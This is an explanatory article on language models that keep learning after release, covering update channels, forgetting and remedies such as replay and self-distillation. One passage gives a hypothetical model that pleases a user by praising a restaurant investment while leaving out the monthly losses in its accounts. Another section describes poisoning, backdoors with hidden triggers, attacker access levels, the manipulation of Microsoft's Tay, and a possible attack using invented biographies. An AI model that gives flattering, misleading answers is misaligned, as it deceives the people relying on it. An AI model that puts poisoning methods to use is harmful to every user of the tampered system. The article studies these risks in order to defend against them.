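# Language models that keep learning after release: effects on accuracy and new security risks

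## What it means for a deployed model to learn

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, freezes it, tests it and releases it. The model does not change after that, so it has no record of last week's election, and a mistake that one user corrects on Monday may reappear for another user on Tuesday. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to build models, or systems around models, that keep taking in new information without losing the abilities they already have.

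Training a new model each time the world changes would solve the problem but cost too much. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), calls full retraining impractical for frequent updates. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, from retraining a small part of the model to saving notes in a file. Each method can correct false answers but also gives outsiders a way to introduce them.

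### Weights, training and the context window

The weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its answers. They start out random. The developer feeds in text, compares the model's prediction for each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. For a text of $T$ tokens, Chen and colleagues write the quantity that training pushes down as

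$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $w_t$ after seeing the ones before it. A token at even odds adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence that turns up often in the training text gains a high probability exactly as a true one does.

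Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with good answers. It can change every weight, or developers can keep the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, usually with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The Transformer magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and its file size to that of one short iPhone video. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

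The context window is the text that a model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has added. The largest windows hold one or two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. A model can learn a lot from this text without any change to its weights. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes writing essays with a model and replacing its bad paragraphs with his own. Its suggestions become good after about four paragraphs, but the improvement disappears when the session ends.

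Changing the weights makes an improvement last, but the model uses the same weights for every topic, so a change for one can damage another. Researchers call the loss of earlier knowledge or skill forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is sudden and severe. Chen and colleagues formally define the goal of continual learning as minimizing the sum of a model's errors over all its tasks, old and new. But the developer trains on data for the current task, and nothing in that data preserves the old abilities.

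### The update loop

An update is any lasting change to a deployed system's behaviour, whether it is made in the system's weights or in text it stores. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses an equally broad definition, which includes saved memories and an agent's revisions of its own instructions as well as changed weights. An update channel is a route by which information from use or the outside world becomes an update.

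Every channel follows a version of the same loop. Someone collects material, such as conversations, ratings, news articles, or the results of finished tasks. They select what the system should learn from it, and this is the easiest point at which to stop a false claim. They update the system, then test it on the new material and on a fixed set of old questions to see whether anything broke. Then they release it and keep the previous version in case they need to restore it (a rollback). The new version's conversations become material for the next round, so a mistake that gets through can reappear in that material.

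Systems vary widely in how much of the loop they go through. A laboratory preparing a named release can spend weeks on selection and testing. A chatbot that saves a note about its user collects, selects and updates within seconds, and usually nobody tests the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses an imaginary coding assistant to illustrate the extreme case. At present, its developers train it, freeze it, evaluate it and leave it in service for months. Once its weights change while it serves users, training and deployment become one process, and people are no longer using the version that passed the evaluation.

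### Where an update sits, whom it reaches and how long it lasts

If a system learns something false, the damage depends on where the falsehood is stored, how many people it reaches and how long it stays there. The channels through which a system can learn differ widely in all three.

| Update channel | Where the change sits | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on new text | All the weights, or an adapter | Everyone on that version; with an adapter, often one customer | Until the next version or a rollback |
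| Editing a single fact | A small part of the weights | Everyone who uses the edited model | Until later training or another edit overwrites it |
| Reinforcement learning, including from users' ratings | All the weights, or an adapter | Everyone on that version | Until the next version or a rollback |
| Test-time learning (changing weights on the inputs that arrive in use) | Usually a small set of weights | Usually one session | Usually until the session ends |
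| Persistent memory (text saved in one session and read in later ones) | Saved text | One user or one team | Until someone deletes or rewrites it |
| Retrieval (fetching documents into the context window before an answer) | A document store or the web | Everyone whose question brings up the document | Until someone changes or removes the document |

The table has no row for ordinary conversations because they leave nothing behind. Saved text is much easier to correct than weights because a person can open the file, read the false line and delete it, whereas nobody can read a falsehood directly from the weights. A change to shared weights also affects every user, whether it corrects an error or plants a false claim.

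### Five kinds of error

Wrong answers have different causes, and a fix for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Learning after release may therefore correct only some wrong answers, though people often hope it will correct them in general.

If a prime minister loses office in autumn, a model that finished training that spring will still give the old name. Either a search or further training can supply the missing information. In November 2026 Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a training method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Another language model writes practice articles and questions about new events, and developers then train the outdated model on them. The researchers tested Synapse on 41 invented scenarios of elections, disasters and sports results set between 2030 and 2035, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Google's Gemma 3 reached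 79.07% accuracy with Synapse, against 53.73% with a competing method, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 73.67% against 63.32%. The updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane. An ordinary database search worked better for these, so the researchers see promise in combining the two. Nobody has yet run the method on a stream of real news.

Other facts, such as a shop's internal refund rules, were never in the training text. The obvious remedy is to give the model the document with the rules when a customer asks. Training the rules into weights that thousands of other businesses share would be a mistake even if it were cheap, because the model might then give their customers the wrong shop's rules.

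Forgetting looks similar because the model again fails at something it should get right. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters and the model gets worse at arithmetic. Training on more letters will make the problem worse. Developers have to protect the old skill during the update, for instance by mixing old examples in with the new.

A model may also guess. If asked for the birthday of a little-known local councillor, for example, it may confidently give a wrong date. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination. Adding the correct birthday would fix that error, but there will always be other facts the model lacks. It therefore needs to abstain in such cases, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The usual scoring discourages abstention by giving a lucky guess more credit than no answer.

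The hardest errors to catch are answers that please the user but mislead him. For example, a user eager to invest his savings in a friend's restaurant pastes in its accounts and asks whether investing is a good idea. The model praises the location and the menu but leaves out that the accounts show a loss every month. He comes away with a false belief, even though everything the model said was true. Giving the model more facts would not help, since the relevant ones were already in its context window. Learning from the user's reaction could do harm, because he may well give the flattering answer a high rating.

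### Who can tamper with an update

Poisoning means placing false or harmful material where a system will learn from it. Sometimes the attacker wants a general decline, or one false claim. In other cases the aim is a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so that ordinary tests miss it. What an attacker can attempt depends on access, which increases down this list:

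1. An ordinary user can type messages and rate answers. If the system stores memories separately for each person, most of the damage stays in the attacker's own account. If the developer pools everyone's feedback for training, it can reach everyone.
2. The author of a web page can publish text that a system may later retrieve, save to memory or collect as training data. This needs no account with the AI company, but the author cannot be sure that the system will ever pick up the page.
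3. A supplier of training data writes or labels the examples themselves, and can choose the wording, the answers and the number of copies.
4. A holder of the weights can fine-tune or edit the model directly and skip every check on incoming data. That might be an employee or a thief. Where a company publishes its weights, it is anyone who downloads them, although the altered copy harms other people only if they use it.

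Danger also depends on how many people can attempt an attack, so it does not simply follow this order. Very few people supply training data to a large laboratory, while almost anyone can open an account or put up a web page. A weak attack that a million people can try may deserve more attention than a strong one that only ten can try.

The best-known early case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, required only the least access. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in what *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called real-time machine learning. Tay's website read "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then generating its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Microsoft took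 it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Tay is anecdotal evidence, and slightly muddled. Parroting requires no learning, so only the tweets Tay composed itself can help show whether it learned from users, and coverage at the time doesn't make clear how it stored what it picked up. Still, the attackers controlled only their own messages, and any selection between those messages and Tay's public output was too weak to stop them. Transformer cites the same danger as a reason to be glad that a thumbs-up in a chat doesn't change a modern model's weights.

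### What companies deploy in late 2026

The leading models still arrive as numbered releases. At the start of December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and Claude Opus 5.5 as the one he mostly used. As far as is publicly known, the weights of the major chatbots stay fixed between such releases, and what looks like learning is stored text. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from Pathways AI in the second half of 2026, describes all current practice as software assembling large collections of text files and inserting them into the model's context at the right moment. But Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory tends to add irrelevant notes to answers, such as advice on a job search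 at the end of an answer about fruit flies.

Some deployed weights change more often. The maker of the code editor Cursor retrains its models on users' reactions and frequently releases new versions. Google lets business customers train adapters for its Gemini models. An adapter changes the answers only for the customer who trains it, and that customer chooses when the change happens. A company can also replace a model's weights without changing the product's name, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell.

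Developers keep a model's weights fixed after release partly out of caution and partly because continuous learning is technically difficult. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, said that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust," meaning that if a system worked yesterday, it should work today. A model that learned continuously could start behaving differently for different users.

Research has gone further than the products. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment, posted as a preprint on 16 November, in which a model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights, a set of graded maths problems and a workspace with training tools switched off. In eight sessions under the main protocol, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session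 started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and no independent group had replicated the result by late November. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

### How hard is continual learning?

Whether models will keep depending on stored text is disputed. In his June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then passing notes on what went wrong to the next student. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any office role. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that models lack this ability, according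 to Transformer. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Two people at Anthropic expected the problem to be solved sooner. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and that the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Explaining his reasoning to Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that a new programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem. He also saw a "good chance" that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two, but thought that most of the economic value would come without this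 ability.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written record of the job, and few other occupations keep one. He added that users report models getting worse at using very long contexts, which Amodei attributed to training on shorter texts than the models later have to handle. Patel's earlier essay gives a more telling example, from programming itself. After Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

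Much of this disagreement is about what counts as learning. If reading six months of notes counts, current systems already do some of it, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If the system has to get better through practice, current systems are still far from it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who answered Patel's essay, thought the gap was one of degree. In his view, models learn too little from each example and are poor at judging whether their own work went well, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then. Views on forgetting don't follow the same split. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models cover only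 about a quarter of intelligence, yet he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argued that the laboratories have little reason to pay for elaborate practice environments that teach models to use a browser or a spreadsheet if models will soon pick up such skills at work. Teaching a common tool once costs less than having every copy learn it separately, which weakens the argument. Patel concedes this for tools like browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

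With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. Early in the year, Lawfare wrote that researchers had yet to make continual learning robust enough for current language models. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if the world has not been transformed by 2036, his default explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning. Amodei's "year or two" runs to February 2028, so his forecast could still prove right. Patel had predicted that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning was another five to ten years away. The first part is hard to judge because memory features might count under a generous definition. But Patel still wrote in 2026, in *The next big breakthrough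 will be AIs learning on the job*, that laboratories throw away their most valuable data, the experience their models gain in use.

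## Further training on new facts

The most direct way to update a released model is to train it further on newer text. This can add new facts to the weights, just as pretraining added the old ones, but the model may also start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to explain and prevent this loss of accuracy.

### How a fact gets into the weights

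Developers can continue pretraining the model on new plain text, such as news articles, so that it learns to predict each next token as before. Or they can turn the articles into questions with answers and train the model on those, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, but only within the answers. Both methods add a fact by making many small changes across the weights, whereas editing methods calculate a change for one chosen fact.

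Both kinds of training only make certain tokens more probable after certain other tokens. For example, training on the sentence "The Lindholm bridge opened in May 2026" makes "May 2026" more probable after "The Lindholm bridge opened in". It does not directly train the model to answer "Which bridge opened in May 2026?", which requires producing the name from the date. Whether the model can use the fact to answer that question depends on how much its internal representations of the two wordings overlap, and the developer has little control over that.

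Developers therefore train models on many wordings of the same fact. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues rephrased each invented biography 50 times to teach it to a model. Synapse, the Georgia Tech method, also supplies extra wordings through its practice articles and questions.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can use newly learned facts to answer questions. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to know about. Some test questions asked about an event directly, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table gives the percentage of questions each version of the model answered correctly.

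| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Direct questions, something right and nothing wrong | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Correct article placed in the context window | 91 | 100 | 100 |

After continued pretraining, the model could rarely produce the facts even when asked directly, so the wording of the questions alone can't explain the result. Fine-tuning on a set of questions and answers about five times as large as the articles worked far better. Its 80% score on indirect questions suggests that most of the facts did carry over, although the paper describes that score as low. Self-distillation, explained below, almost closed the gap. Giving the model the right article produced the best results,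 although a real search system would sometimes fetch the wrong one.

### New facts can damage old ones

For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned models on familiar and unfamiliar facts in varying proportions. The models learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and their hallucinations increased linearly as they learned them. The researchers concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

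Gekhman and a largely different team later rebuilt the experiment to find the cause, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). To establish what a model already knew, they asked it each question 20 times, each time with three randomly chosen examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts that they had kept out of training. They counted a wrong answer on this test as a hallucination, because the model had answered the question correctly before.

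The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from training on unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

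After training that included new facts, versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion weights were 11 to 12 points less accurate than after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points on facts the models knew less firmly, which they had originally answered correctly in only some of the 20 attempts. A developer who tests an updated model only on facts it knew well will therefore underestimate the harm.

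Continued pretraining can do the same damage. Dang and colleagues gave a model a second round of continued pretraining on text made from questions and answers about invented people. With their original settings, accuracy on birth years the model had already learned was 65.5% if the birth years in the new text had also been learned before, and 56.0% if they were new. With ten times as much text, the figures were 81.7% and 13.0%. Smaller batches and shorter passages also made the damage worse. Like using more text, they increase the number of times training adjusts the weights, and the researchers suspect that these extra adjustments cause the greater damage.

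### Why the damage happens

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The model might have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. It might learn to guess, because every training example contains an answer, even for facts it doesn't know. Or new facts might interfere with similar old ones because the model represents them in similar ways.

To separate these, the researchers taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million place-like names cut its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes cut it by at most 4.

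The damage also increased gradually with the names' similarity to real cities. The researchers made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of a code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each set resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. After 10,000 new facts of each kind, accuracy had fallen by 2.1 points for codes (similarity 0.45), 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate sets (0.58 and 0.64), and 10.3 points for place-like names (0.71).

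A simple model of memory explains this pattern. Suppose that the network stores each subject as a list of numbers $k$, called a key, and links it to an answer. One training step on a new subject then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent answer $y$ and the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average over the answers the model currently predicts. The angle brackets measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the first part raises the score of "Greece". The second part determines which old subjects are affected. Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, so the score of "Greece" rises for Milan too, while a random code has almost no effect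 on Milan.

Many such changes partly cancel out, so their combined size grows roughly with the square root of the number of new facts. Ten times as many facts with the same overlap disturb an old one about three times as much. The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, so a fact is easier to lose if its right answer was only slightly more likely to begin with. This fits the heavier losses among facts that the model had learned less firmly.

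The evidence for interference is good, but it doesn't rule out the other two explanations. The experiment may never have approached the model's capacity. Choosing one of 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million such facts come to about one bit for every 200 weights. The researchers also counted errors only on facts the model had previously learned, so learning to guess could still matter for facts it never learned. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work by Katie Kang and others in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar training examples.

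### The kind of fact and the wording of the question

Dang and colleagues studied what happens when the unfamiliar facts are all of one kind. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about people from this group, except that every question about one kind of fact, such as birth years, was about someone not in its earlier training.

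Average accuracy on that kind of fact for known people outside the fine-tuning set fell from 54% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by only about 1.5 points, and accuracy on a separate set of real facts fell from 20% to 16%. A version of the experiment with only real facts gave a similar pattern.

Keeping familiar facts in the training set mattered more than limiting the number of new ones. Accuracy fell gradually when the researchers replaced only some of the birth years and kept the familiar ones, but even a small number of new birth years seriously damaged accuracy when they removed the familiar ones. A filter that admits only claims the model finds unlikely could therefore produce an especially harmful training set, because it would exclude familiar facts.

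Someone who supplies training data might be able to make a model less accurate about real people by including a batch of invented biographies. A fact-checker could not disprove them, because they contradict no known fact. Dang and colleagues did not test such an attack, but their results suggest that keeping familiar examples of the same kind in every batch could help prevent it.

The researchers also measured how much attention the model gave to a person's name as it began to state the fact. Attention measures how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. After training on new facts, the model relied less on the name and more on the surrounding words, which would explain why it gave plausible answers about the wrong person. Its errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on test questions that used nearly the same words but meant something different,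 and by 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning in different words.

Attention is probably only part of the cause. Hallucinations became less common when the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers stable during training. But on the real facts, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further.

The timing of the damage is also unclear. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, it appeared as the model learned the new facts. Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three passes through the data, although they note that 20 passes let the model learn most of the unfamiliar facts. Training on a fact may therefore do some harm even before the model can reliably recall it.

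### Replaying old examples

The oldest remedy is to mix earlier training examples in with the new ones, usually called replay or rehearsal. With $\alpha$ setting how much the old examples count, training pushes down

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha L_{\text{old}}$$

An update that improves the model on the new facts but makes it worse on the old examples raises the second term. Chen and colleagues consider replay the most direct protection against forgetting, but it requires developers to store the old data, which may be private. A company that adapts someone else's model may never have had that data.

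Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which trains a model on new facts first and then on a small batch of facts it already knows. In their worst case, the first stage contained only new facts. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end helped considerably more than shuffling the same examples in from the start. The final batch also protected accuracy on kinds of fact it didn't contain, so it did more than reinforce particular answers.

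However, the tests covered only facts that the model knew before fine-tuning. The model would score just as well on them if the final stage had erased the new facts. Before relying on KnownPatch, a developer would need to check that the model still knows the new facts afterward.

### Protecting the weights

If old examples are unavailable, developers can instead penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old abilities. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, pushes down

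$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is weight $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value before the update, $F_i$ is an estimate of its importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving an important weight costs a lot, while an unimportant one can move almost freely.

Kaplan and colleagues tried to preserve old facts with elastic weight consolidation, a plain penalty on distance from the old weights, ordinary weight decay and LoRA adapters of several sizes, but these methods worked poorly. Accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adapters leave the original weights untouched, but the model's answers depend on both sets of weights, so an active adapter can still interfere with old facts. Removing the adapter brings them back. Chen and colleagues rate separate modules as strong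 protection against forgetting, but this requires a system that can determine when to switch each one on.

Freezing part of the model altogether can work better. Attention layers carry information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model still learned the question format and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93.1%, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94.1% of the new facts, but its accuracy on old facts fell to 78.2%.

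Freezing part of a model is useful when a company wants to teach it a format or tone without adding facts. It might also keep out false claims hidden in the examples, though the researchers did not test this. How much to freeze is less clear. In an appendix on larger models, they write that training all the attention layers still causes forgetting and that only one component of those layers is safe to train. Their figures for the smallest model show no such difference between training the full layers and training that component alone.

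### Staying close to the old answers

Self-distillation limits changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. It needs a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the old model gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1 when asked where Milan is, and the new one gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23, and it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

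Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on known facts so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy, called the teacher, and went on training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together. For each token, training pushed down

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{student}})$$

In self-distillation, one loss term trains the student on the new answers and another penalises it for drifting from the teacher. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the student learned almost as many new facts, with a gap of less than 1.5 points. In the larger models, self-distillation prevented about 80% of the forgetting.

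Self-distillation succeeds where penalties on the weights fail because a small change in the weights can reverse an answer, while a large one may change none. Ordinary fine-tuning on place-like names moved the model's representations of held-out places by about 11%. With self-distillation they moved by about 5%, the same as when the model learned random codes.

The experiment added facts that the model lacked, such as which country an obscure place is in. But a deployed model often has to replace an outdated fact, such as the name of a prime minister. The teacher still gives the old answer in such cases, and the penalty pulls the student back towards it. The developer would probably have to weaken the penalty for these facts, and the results don't show how well that would work.

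### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve old abilities even without a penalty for drift. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, using different training settings, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more of their earlier ability on general tests than those trained with reinforcement learning.

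The two methods push down similar quantities:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the training answers, and $A$ is how much better an answer scored than others to the same question. In fine-tuning, the answers come from outside the model, while in reinforcement learning the model writes them itself (on-policy data) and training also makes bad answers less likely.

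To find out which difference mattered, the researchers tried two more methods. When they trained the model only on its own correct answers, it forgot as little as with reinforcement learning. When they trained it on good and bad answers from outside the model, it forgot about as much as with fine-tuning. The important difference was therefore the use of on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates. The model already considers these answers fairly likely, so learning from them changes it less.

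That distance, the KL divergence between the original and updated models on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment. Measures of change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, which fits the poor results of the weight penalties. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The researchers also worked out the training labels that would solve the image task with the least possible divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

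The result applies to skills more than to facts. If a model never produces the name of a newly elected prime minister, training has no correct answer to reward. The general tests also don't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, and further training can weaken those refusals too.

### A teacher that has read the article

The self-distillation in the disaster experiment gets around this problem by giving the teacher the missing information. For each question $x$, the teacher also sees helpful text $c$, such as an example answer or an article. The student, which is the same model without that text, writes an answer. Training then brings the student's probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's:

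$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The researchers got better results when they reversed the two sides of the divergence. The student trains on its own answers and learns to respond as it would if it had read the text. In one test with software tools, the model solved 42% of tasks unaided and all of them when given a suitable example, as the teacher is. A model fine-tuned on the examples differed from the original nearly twice as much as the teacher did.

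When the researchers used this method to teach one model three skills in sequence, the model kept the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged them with each new skill. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much training time. Its results also depend on how well the model can use the text it is given. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's habits and began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text. More seriously, if the teacher answers as though a false article were true, the student will learn the error.

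Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, address what happens over many updates. Even if each step moves the model only slightly, the steps can add up to a large change. They therefore aim for a compromise between student and teacher at each token and add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}}\,\|\,P),\qquad Q\propto P^{\,1-\lambda}\,T^{\,\lambda}$$

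$P$, $T$ and $P_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities from the student, the teacher and the frozen original. The target $Q$ shifts from the student's own distribution at $\lambda=0$ to the teacher's at $\lambda=1$. The method sets $\lambda$ separately for each token, according to how much of the teacher's information the developer wants to pass on, while $\mu$ controls how strongly the student is kept close to the original. On general tests, 73% of results stayed within half a point of the original model's, against 52% for the best competing method. The results don't show how well the method protects old facts when an update adds new ones, because the models were learning new skills, although the tests did include general knowledge. Permanently keeping the student close to the original could also make outdated facts harder to replace.

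### Gains in one field and losses elsewhere

Companies usually fine-tune a model to improve it on their own subject, so they need to know whether the improvement outweighs the errors that the training causes elsewhere. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. On test questions, 43.9% of the model's answers were correct, 37.8% were correct but added unnecessary details, and 18.4% were wrong or only partly right. The test was fairly easy because its questions closely resembled the training ones. These figures cover only the model after fine-tuning, so they don't show how many errors the training added or removed.

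Training a model on a specialist subject can make it worse at that subject. In the 2026 self-distillation study, ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5%. The training answers left out the reasoning, and the model began to reason less. With self-distillation, its accuracy rose to 43.7%. This test measured medical reasoning, not hallucination about other subjects.

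Kaplan and colleagues provide a closer before-and-after comparison, although they trained for general instruction-following rather than a specialist field. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They measured how often another language model rated its answers above a reference answer, and separately tested its accuracy on facts it could state correctly before fine-tuning.

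| Training method | Answers preferred by the judge | Accuracy on old facts | Change in accuracy from the start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the preference score by nearly 12 points but lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 points. That trade-off may be acceptable for a writing assistant, but it probably isn't for a medical reference tool. Self-distillation improved both measures. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers took the preference scores at the fourth pass through the data and the factual scores at the end of training.

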